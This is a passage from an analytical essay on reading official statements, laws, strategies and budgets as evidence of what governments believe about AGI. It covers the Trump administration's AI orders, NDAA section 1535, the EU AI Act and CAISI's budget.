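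But those interests partly conflict. An investor in AI companies may want less regulation and so play down the danger, but also profits when people expect AI to change everything, which is a reason to promote the idea of AGI. Krishnan and Sacks passed up that second benefit, so their doubts about AGI were probably real. Krishnan's "proven wrong" looks premature after the progress of 2026, but he may still have believed it.

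Sacks has also accused his opponents of strategic invocation, describing AI alarm as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Adelstein, a critic of this theory, told Fortune (2025) that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the wealthy donors talk about. Adelstein added that a risk shouldn't be dismissed just because some rich people take it seriously. Showing that Sacks or his opponents have a motive makes their speech less informative, but it doesn't show that they are lying, let alone that their claims are false.

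### The "hoax" posts and a divided cabinet

On 14 September 2026, Trump himself dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" in his posts. Two days earlier Amodei had called for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk had echoed him. ABC News reports that shares slipped on the morning of the 14th because a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips and construction materials. AI was also becoming a political liability, with midterm elections less than two months away. A president in that position has a strong bias towards calming people, so under the cheap-talk model his reassurance should change few minds.

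The posts probably reflect Trump's view, at least loosely, because he has been consistent about AI. Basu calls him an AI accelerationist from the start. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own. On the day of the posts, he also phoned in to a technology conference and told the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over". His interests have been just as consistent, however, so they could also explain the posts.

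But Trump also wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. These remarks suggest that he did not think AI was entirely harmless. He may have meant hacking, politics or nothing very definite, and readers can't tell which from a social media post.

Several people around him reportedly held different views. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relays The Atlantic's account that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Washington to stay out of the way. The Daily Beast, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that in May Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute phone call to drop an executive order that would have tightened oversight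 of new models. Wiles and Bessent then began meeting almost daily with other officials worried about the lack of safeguards. They eventually got Trump to sign a more limited version of the order.

That history changes how an observer should read the June order and its voluntary reviews. The president may have lacked the legal power to require licences, but the text also came out of a dispute between advisers and matched neither camp's view of the danger.

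The reported positions don't predict conduct very well either. Lutnick, who reportedly didn't want the government to interfere, had signed the June letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Perhaps he dislikes general rules but accepts intervention in particular emergencies, or the newspapers' sources may have simplified his views.

Those sources have their own biases. An aide who favours regulation benefits if readers think the chief of staff does too. Officials have denied the split on the record. A White House spokesperson told Curi that talk of divisions over AI was "fake news", and Scott Kupor, who helps lead the president's new AI task force, later said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else". But they had an equally obvious reason to deny it. If the Journal is right about the near-daily meetings, they are better evidence than the leaks or the denials,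 because a treasury secretary has little time to spare.

The split may already be out of date. AFP reported in New Vision's *Under the bus* (2026) that disagreements over AI, China and Iran came into the open after the midterms. Wiles is no longer chief of staff. She had been the White House's undisputed coordinator on AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

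### What "super intelligence" now means in Washington

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the order that renamed AI "super intelligence". A reader who found both documents in an archive might think he had changed his mind.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump proposed the name at the United Nations a week before ordering agencies to use it, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The order mentions no other consultation. It defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI, so the term covers even spam filters. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

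On the same day, technology companies signed a separate one-page accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk as signatories. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord sets no penalties and no timeline, so companies appear to face no consequences for breaking it. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor and other officials disagree, because they think outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. If they are right, a company that misleads its board about safety could face serious consequences, but under laws that existed before the accord.

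Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has no budget or legal authority, so its name is weaker evidence that the government expects superintelligence than it might otherwise have been. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating two of the AI companies.

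The Force is more than symbolic, though. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members, and it has 120 days to turn the views of rival camps into recommendations. Its membership suggests that the administration considers AI important and politically difficult, but we can't infer anything about the administration's views on AGI from the Force's name.

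The order has also made a popular research method unreliable. For years analysts have tracked official interest in a subject by counting how often its name appears. Suppose a department publishes 200 press releases about AI in the year before the order and 200 in the year after, and that 150 of the later ones say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A count would show the new term rising from 0 to 150 releases and the old one falling from 200 to 50. An analyst could mistake this change in wording for a surge of belief in superintelligence or a collapse of interest in AI.

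Adding the two counts together solves only part of the problem. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, so the same department will use both terms for the same software. Some agencies also switched sooner than others, so a comparison between them measures how quickly their press offices complied with the order. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest repeating their study every month on a fixed set of sources, but they chose their Federal Register documents by searching for AI keywords. Anyone who repeats the search without adding the new term will miss documents that use only that term.

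The remaining, slower option is to look for passages about what a system might do, such as replace most office workers or escape its operators' control, and ignore what the writer calls it. For example, a department that budgets for "SI-enabled document search" expects only a tool that searches documents.

### When an official's words are informative

A statement deserves more weight when the speaker would have preferred to say something else. A finance minister who wants calm gives something up by warning of danger, so according to the cheap-talk model, the warning should change more minds than a reassurance would. Von der Leyen's forecast deserves less weight because it supported her case for a flexible budget.

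Observers have to judge the speaker's interests correctly. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them, and treated such calls as suspicious. Under the model, executives are more believable when they ask for rules that would hurt their companies. But Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worry that new rules could protect the leading companies from competition. If they are right, the executives aren't speaking against their interests.

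Private statements are often better evidence than public ones because the speaker has fewer audiences and so fewer reasons to distort. One example is the briefing in which Britain's health secretary was told that the annual chance of a pandemic was 3%. But privacy doesn't help when the speaker wants something from the listener. Altman's 2017 warning was also private, but it came with a request for billions of dollars.

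Officials' public remarks can differ widely from what they discuss in private. In October, Bessent complained publicly about "alarmism without solutions" from parts of the AI community and said that America must not lose its lead to China. Yet Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, the month before. That discussion and the near-daily meetings suggest that he was more worried than he sounded in the interview. They don't suggest that he expects an AI takeover, since the talks also covered cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups.

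An oath discourages lying because a witness who knowingly deceives a legislature or a court can go to prison. The threat helps with questions of fact, such as what a test of a model found, who received the results, or whether a plan exists for losing control of an AI system, but it has little effect on forecasts. When Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies, no prosecutor could have shown that he didn't believe it. Legislators who want to know what officials think about AGI would do better to ask them which briefings they have read and what they changed afterwards.

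A commitment that outsiders can check is even more useful, because they don't have to judge the speaker's sincerity. The United States plans to propose a system through which it and China would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Trump has said that he doesn't want an AI safety deal with China, so the plan may not go ahead. If it does, observers can find out whether the two governments have agreed on what counts as an incident, and whether anyone is on duty to receive warnings. A definition that covers only hacking would be consistent with a government's belief that rogue AI is a hoax. That belief would be much harder to reconcile with a definition that covers models acting against their operators' wishes.

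## National strategies and laws

Laws and strategies are usually better evidence than speeches of what a government believes, because a law stays in force until it expires or somebody repeals it, and a strategy gives officials tasks that others can ask about later. How much better depends on what the law or strategy obliges anyone to do.

### A ladder of commitment

| Rung | Example | Who gives something up | What else could produce it |
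|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | A promise to lead the world in AI | Nobody | A wish to attract investors or impress allies |
| Order to study | A committee to examine AGI | Officials, who lose some working time | A wish to postpone a decision, or to please a colleague or lobby group |
| Duty with a deadline | A plan for losing control of an AI system, due within a year | An agency that others can blame if it is late | Imitation of another government, or a general law covering every hazard |
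| Binding rule with penalties | Compulsory tests of frontier models, with fines | Companies, and the politicians they will then oppose | Fear of smaller harms, protection of local firms, public anger |

The higher a text ranks on this ladder, the fewer governments would adopt it without a belief that supports it. Almost any government will announce that it means to lead the world in AI, whatever it believes, so an aspiration has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An order to study AGI suggests that someone influential thinks the subject might matter, but governments commission studies when they are undecided, and sometimes to put off a decision.

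A deadline is some evidence that a government takes AGI seriously, because the legislature is likely to question an agency that misses it. A government that thought AGI absurd would have little reason to risk that criticism. Penalties are stronger evidence. Companies fight rules that could lead to fines, so the politicians who pass them face lobbying, lawsuits and blame if an industry moves abroad, and politicians who doubt the danger have good reason to give in to that pressure.

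The ladder ranks texts only by how firmly they commit a government. A law that fines companies for unlabelled deepfakes ranks at the top, for example, but is no evidence of what the government believes about AGI.

### A committee on AGI

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and spending limits for the US military. Congress passes one nearly every year, even when it is deadlocked on other subjects, so members attach proposals that might never pass alone. Kraus notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) that most of the federal AI legislation passed since the release of ChatGPT was attached to the NDAA.

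*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other named members are the second-in-command of each military service and of the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries (for purchasing, research, intelligence and finance) and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add more members.

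The committee has six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
2. Analyse forecasts of the technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to brain-inspired chips, over several time horizons.
3. Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Study how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders.
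5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and AGI, and develop defences.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee expires on 31 December 2027. Section 1535 falls between the second and third rungs because it orders a study and sets deadlines, but has no penalty for missing them.

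Five months before the act passed, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill for a very similar committee. Both texts give the committee the same members, two deadlines and expiry date, but other parts changed.

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
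| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| What the strategy covers | Adopting AGI | Adopting, governing and overseeing "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Technical guardrails as well, and a study of whether people can override the AI |
| Money | Purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees among the options | A broad estimate of funding, staff and infrastructure |
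| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Most of these changes make the committee easier for AGI skeptics to accept. Any new model is more advanced than the existing ones, so the Pentagon could satisfy much of section 1535 by studying next year's chatbots. The final text also drops the loans and purchase commitments in Rounds's bill, which a government would want if it meant to pay for AGI. But it gives the committee harder questions about human control and requires the members to meet, so the changes don't simply reflect a loss of belief.

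The missing definition of AGI could matter most. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition instead, under which an AGI can match or exceed people across any task. A committee using that definition could honestly report that AGI was some way off, but it might have to report that AGI had arrived if it used Rounds's, which requires only the potential to match people at most mental tasks.

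### How a doubter and a believer would vote

Suppose two legislators consider section 1535 on its own merits. One is a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI this decade at 1 in 100. The committee might use up $2 million worth of officials' time. If AGI came and caught the military unprepared, the loss might be $10 billion, and the committee's work might prevent a tenth of it. By the earlier formula, the committee is worth having if the probability is at least

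$2 million / (0.1 × $10 billion) = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. The sceptic votes yes. So does a colleague who is convinced that AGI is two years away, although that colleague would have wanted full-time staff, a budget and a report well before 2027.

If 95% of believers and 80% of doubters would support the section, a yes vote is about 1.2 times as likely from a believer as from a doubter. It should raise an observer's probability that a legislator expects AGI soon from 0.3 to about 0.34. A vote between the two texts would have been more informative, because a believer has reasons to prefer Rounds's version and a doubter has reasons to avoid it. Congress never held that vote, and the final vote wasn't on section 1535 alone. Members had to accept or reject the whole act, which also covered pay rises and ships.

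The section is better evidence of what the few people who wrote it and kept it in believed. Legislators often introduce bills just to take a position, but a Pentagon committee on AGI is unlikely to win Rounds many votes in South Dakota, so he probably thought the subject important. But the idea may not have started with legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports that it helped to shape section 1626 of the Senate's defence bill and section 235 of the House's, and that the final section drew on both. As with von der Leyen's forecast, a belief in an official text may have come from outside the government.

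Congress also provided no staff or money for the committee, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026). The same act authorises $150 million a year for two years to run new controls on American investment in sensitive foreign technologies, according to Kraus. A committee of generals and under secretaries needs far less money than an investment-screening programme, so the difference in funding doesn't show how much Congress cares about each. But if Congress had expected AGI within the committee's two-year life, it would probably have paid for a few analysts.

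Deadlines can also suggest what legislators expect. Section 1533 of the act orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 would be unlikely to choose those dates. However, Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress sometimes gives agencies too little time, so its members may have chosen dates the Pentagon could meet rather than dates that matched their forecasts. The section also exempts systems with fewer than 500 users a year, which could include a very powerful model that only a few specialists are allowed to use.

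### What the Pentagon did next

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say with confidence whether the committee met its first deadline. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee had been set up or had met. The act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either event, so this lack of evidence is almost as likely if the committee is meeting in private as if nobody has set it up.

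Testimony from the chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, provides slightly stronger evidence. Stanley, whose post carries a seat on the committee by law, gave evidence on military AI to a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) covers seven fast-track projects, a chatbot platform with more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 AI agents already in use in the department. It mentions neither the committee nor AGI. If Stanley considered the committee important, the hearing was a good opportunity to mention it, since the subcommittee's parent committee will receive the report. But Stanley was there to describe current programmes, and a committee only a few weeks old may have had nothing to report.

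The statement does show that the Pentagon expects a lot from AI of some kind. It describes plans for computing centres of 100 megawatts or more to train the "largest, most complex" models on classified data. The uses it gives for AI are choosing targets, moving supplies and analysing drone footage, all of which a general could want without believing that AGI is possible.

In a letter of 3 March, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks asked the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Banks wanted to know whether AI could become so good at AI research that it improved itself rapidly, whether that could give one country an enduring lead, and how the United States would detect a secret Chinese project. These questions suggest that he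 sees AI as more than better office software. But he also wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow and that it is wise to prepare for both, which is a reason to plan for AGI even without expecting it.

Hegseth's department must write the policy on AGI risks, but his own strategy, from January 2026, has already told its staff to put speed first. The strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its operators intend. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows the military's adoption of AI. The sentence about alignment is ambiguous. Its drafters may have thought that a badly aligned system would cause little harm, or they may have feared serious harm but feared falling behind China more.

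The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. This looks like decoupling of stated policy from practice, although the vacancies could reflect trouble recruiting AI specialists rather than indifference.

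Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could bring about real changes, as similar Pentagon committees have in software and autonomous systems, or could mainly serve to satisfy Congress, as others have. If it started late, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and its members may send subordinates who lack the authority to settle anything difficult. The published part of the report will be the first good evidence of which happened. Dates for AGI, or conditions under which commanders should stop using a system, would show that somebody had made a judgement. A list of technologies to monitor would be weaker evidence, because a junior officer could write one in a few days.

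### From a Manhattan Project to a study of one

The strongest call for American action on AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in its November 2024 annual report. Congressional leaders appoint the commission's members, but it can only advise Congress. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It also recommended long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a rating that would give AI supplies top priority in defence production.

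The recommendation is the weakest kind of evidence, however dramatic its wording, because the commissioners did not have to find the money or answer for losing it. The commission exists to examine the dangers of America's relationship with China, so it has a standing reason to recommend large responses. Its members may well have believed that AGI was within reach. But Congress, which would have had to pay, did not create the programme in the next two defence acts, and section 1535 was the closest it came.

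In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which the order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission is meant to speed up scientific research by giving AI systems access to the national laboratories' data and computers. It is a large undertaking, but it differs from a project to build AGI, since a government can want faster discoveries in chemistry without pursuing AGI.

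AGI returned to Congress in the debate over the 2027 defence act. In March 2026 With Honor (2026), a group that works with military veterans in Congress, asked senators to add AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, and to make the chief digital and AI officer responsible for threats from AGI. In June Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered an amendment that would have done the second of these in much more detail. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have created an AGI Preparedness Initiative in the Pentagon, with orders to:

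- define several tiers of AGI by what the systems can do, including deceiving people and producing more powerful AI;
- run war games about AGI crises and write plans for responding to them;
- limit the spread of the most dangerous systems, possibly by adapting the rules for nuclear secrets;
- work its findings into the military's war plans within a year;
- assess the value of a secure, Pentagon-led project to develop AGI.

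The last item is a weaker form of the commission's 2024 recommendation that Congress build AGI. By 2026, Harrigan wanted the Pentagon to study whether to build it.

The amendment would have been much better evidence than section 1535 if it had become law, because a sceptic can tolerate a committee but would object to rewriting war plans around a machine they think will never exist. Since a member gives up very little by submitting an amendment, the proposal mainly shows what Harrigan and his advisers thought.

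Harrigan wanted the new section at the end of subtitle B of the act's second title. *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in a text dated 8 December, has 28 sections in that subtitle, including ones on data security for AI systems and assessing quantum computers, but none on AGI. This doesn't prove that negotiators rejected the idea, because provisions can move to other parts of an act. The year before, the ideas in the House's section 235 ended up thirteen titles away.

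The 2027 proposals that did best in committee concern AI the military already has. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists a legal review process for autonomous weapons, with standards for human judgement and a central store of incident reports. It also lists security standards for AI agents, a department-wide system for using agents "at scale and speed", and an assessment of whether soldiers who rely on AI will lose their skills. AGI doesn't appear among its items on AI. The security standards could reflect a fear that agents will disobey, or only a concern about hackers.

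### Strategies and risk assessments

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 doesn't mention AGI and gives no date for any level of AI ability. Most of it is about building data centres, cutting regulation and getting AI into wider use. The passage closest to the subject of loss of control says that even experts poorly understand why a model gives a particular answer, and treats this as an obstacle to using AI where lives are at stake. The plan assigns DARPA to lead research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also warns that the most powerful models may soon help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and tells CAISI to test for this.

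An administration can therefore plan for one kind of catastrophe while leaving AGI out. Some of the testing has gone ahead through CAISI's agreements with companies, and legislators have proposed writing CAISI into law. Substantive progress on the rest of the plan has been uneven, as the Wilson Center's count showed, but the Pentagon has moved quickly on adoption. Stanley reports that since the plan came out, his office has cut the time for awarding some contracts from years to as little as 45 days.

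The US intelligence agencies publish an annual assessment of foreign threats. The March 2025 edition judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The 2030 date refers to China's aims, though, and China could reach that position with AI well below human level. Because the assessment covers foreign threats, it would probably omit the danger that an American company might lose control of its own model, even if that danger worries the analysts.

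One American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, did order officials to look at such dangers directly. Congress also passed it as part of a defence act. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back or destroy civilisation over the next 30 years, and to report within a year and then every ten years. The law also called for a strategy to keep civilians alive after a catastrophe. Its sponsors introduced it months before the release of ChatGPT, so they weren't reacting to the chatbot.

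Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the law's deadline. They examined AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They concluded that AI could worsen several of the other dangers, could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might cause people to lose power over their own affairs. They could estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but they had no comparable record for AI and stressed how uncertain the risk was.

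This official document describes loss of control as a serious risk, but it does not establish that the US government holds that view, because Congress asked about a whole class of disasters and RAND's staff supplied the answer on AI. The government would have adopted the view if it had acted on it, for instance by writing the plan for survivors with an AI disaster in mind. The ten-year interval between assessments is also hard to reconcile with an expectation that AGI is near, since an agency that followed the timetable exactly could publish its next assessment in the 2030s.

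Britain has set out its ambitions and its worries about AI in separate documents. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government, makes 50 recommendations on computing, data, skills and adoption. Ministers agreed to take them forward. The best-known target is to expand public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030, which is easier to check than a general aim because it has a number and a date. However, a government that expected AI to be only a very successful industry would also want this expansion.

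The National Risk Register is the public version of the assessments that described pandemic influenza as Britain's gravest civil emergency. For acute risks, such as a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, it gives a likelihood, an impact and a reasonable worst case. The 2023 edition classed AI as a chronic risk, a slower problem that isn't scored this way. Its examples were more disinformation and, if Britain handled AI badly, a less competitive economy. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis.

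Because the classification gives the risk no worst-case scenario, nobody has to plan hospital beds or emergency powers for it. Officials may have chosen it because they doubted that AI could cause a sudden disaster, or because they had no data to estimate the likelihood of one. They may also have assumed that an AI disaster would take the form of a cyberattack or an epidemic, which the register already covers. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, studies loss of control, so some part of the state thinks the problem is worth studying.

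In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the British government promised to seek suitable legislation on the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Ministers may have stopped fearing such models, or they may have been more afraid of offending Washington and the AI companies.

### Europe's binding rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose" models, a term that covers ordinary chatbots and doesn't mean AGI. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The United States has no comparable federal statute on frontier models, and in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according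 to Robles in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

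The introductory text of the EU AI Act lists the harms its drafters had in mind, including major accidents, help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and loss of control over systems whose aims differ from ours. It also lists discrimination and disinformation. The code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply is narrower. It requires them to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

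European lawmakers thus took loss of control seriously enough to make companies check for it, but that doesn't mean most of them expected it. The list includes so many harms that a member who feared only disinformation could vote for the same duties as one who feared loss of control. The fines also don't show which harms lawmakers feared most. A company that runs a banned social-scoring system faces a fine of up to 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for neglecting the risk of an engineered virus.

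The history of the rules is better evidence of lawmakers' beliefs than the wording is. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, contained nothing on general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on duties for these models in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. That November, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and France and Germany both had promising AI companies to protect. Lawmakers who insisted on binding duties risked losing the whole Act. But the agreed threshold initially covered mainly American models, so European developers bore little of the burden. Lawmakers could therefore have accepted the duties for protectionist reasons, without any view on AI catastrophe.

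In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were to take effect in August 2026. The proposal would move them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Businesses had also complained for months that the Act would hold Europe back.

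The European Commission's proposal to postpone the rules for AI used in hiring shows, at most, that it would accept more ordinary harms, such as biased hiring decisions, for a while in return for relief for business. It doesn't prove that the Commission had stopped worrying about AI, because the proposal left in force the duties for systemic-risk models, which address different dangers, such as a model that helps build a weapon. If the Commission had suspended the tests for dangerous models and kept the hiring rules on schedule, an observer would have had good reason to conclude that it no longer feared a catastrophe.

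## Budgets and official growth forecasts

Most of the laws and strategies described so far committed little public money, and section 1535 came with none. In a budget, a government has to choose between AI and other spending, and it plans taxes and borrowing around its official growth forecast. Budgets and forecasts are harder to write for show than strategies, but they are easy to misread without knowing their conventions.

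### Four figures for one office

The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. For any year, an office such as CAISI can have four different budget figures, any of which may appear in a headline.

| Stage | Who decides | What it does | CAISI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The agency, its department and the White House budget office | Tells Congress what the president wants | $28 million for 2027 |
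| Authorisation | The committees that handle the subject, then Congress and the president | Permits a programme and suggests a level, but provides no money | $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, in a bill |
| Appropriation | The appropriations committees, then Congress and the president | Gives the agency legal power to spend | Up to $10 million for 2026 |
| Spending | The agency, under White House supervision | Pays staff and contractors | About $15 million available in 2026, including part of a loan |

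CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Gates and Szakal (2026) set out the budget calendar in *NIST Budget Update*. NIST sends its request to the department, which sends a version to the White House, which sends another to Congress. Each aligns the request with its own priorities. The process takes well over a year, so officials began work on the 2027 request long before the alarm over Anthropic's models in the spring of 2026. The 2028 request will be the first they could write with those models in mind.

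A budget request is also a bargaining position. For 2027, the president requested no money for a NIST programme that advises small manufacturers, and the House's version of the budget restored the full $175 million. A president who expects Congress to save a popular programme can propose abolishing it and look thrifty without political damage. Similarly, a president could request a large AI safety budget and expect Congress to refuse.

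Even an appropriation doesn't guarantee that the money will be spent. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) describes "pocket rescissions", in which the White House takes back money near the end of a fiscal year, too late for Congress to object. An administration's budget request and what it did with the money are therefore better evidence of its beliefs than the appropriation, which is better evidence of what Congress would accept.

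### CAISI's year

Trump signed the law that funded CAISI for 2026 on 23 January, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026), almost four months into the fiscal year. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the deal, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST therefore had to spend at least $55 million on AI research, but it could have given CAISI less than $10 million.

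That month Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop 2026). The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million.

Gates and Szakal give two sets of reasons for the increase. One is to speed up AI innovation and the spread of American AI abroad. The other is to test commercial systems for threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, study Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress. An official could have supported the request out of concern for exports alone or out of fear of an engineered virus. The outside campaign for more money was just as mixed. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories, including AI safety groups, universities and the software company Workday, urged House appropriators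 to increase NIST's funding. Their main argument was American competitiveness.

In June Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

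Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes another obstacle. A House rule keeps a new bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Transformer's sources say this rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The House Science Committee's record lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn, so the sources were probably wrong on that detail. The ceiling may still explain why Obernolte gave up. If so, the $20 million is weak evidence of how dangerous anyone on the committee thought AI was, because the rule allowed no more.

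The unanimous vote isn't much stronger evidence, because a member who doubted AGI could easily support a small testing office. A less noticed amendment, adopted by voice vote, is more informative. In it, the committee told CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. Many people who expect AGI soon think it will arrive this way, and a legislator who thought of AI as better office software would have had little reason to ask for the assessment. However, nobody had to give anything up to agree to it.

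### How the baseline changes the story

The request that would more than double CAISI's budget would also cut the budget of its parent agency, NIST. The cut is more than half if the comparison includes the $663 million of earmarks that Congress put in NIST's 2026 budget, and about a quarter if it doesn't. Earmarks are projects that individual legislators choose, often in their own districts. Presidents don't usually request them, so including them exaggerates the cut.

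| What is compared | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | $1,847.1 million | $854.0 million | −54% |
| NIST without earmarks | $1,183.9 million | $854.0 million | −28% |
| NIST's laboratory programmes without earmarks | $843.9 million | $729.2 million | −14% |
| CAISI, by NIST's count | $11 million | $28 million | +155% |
| CAISI, counting this year's share of the loan | About $15 million | $28 million | +87% |

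More than half of the 28% cut comes from abolishing the programme for small manufacturers. The laboratories would lose about $115 million overall, and their other work would lose more than that because CAISI would gain $17 million. Officials chose to expand CAISI while cutting nearly everything around it, which suggests that the White House has not lost interest in testing AI, as the 54% figure alone might imply. *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations* (James, 2026) reports that the request would also cut the main science agencies, such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, by 31.3%.

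CAISI's 2026 baseline is also uncertain. Congress allowed up to $10 million, NIST's budget office counted $11 million, and Transformer counted $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The increase is large from any of these baselines, but almost twice as large from NIST's figure as from Transformer's.

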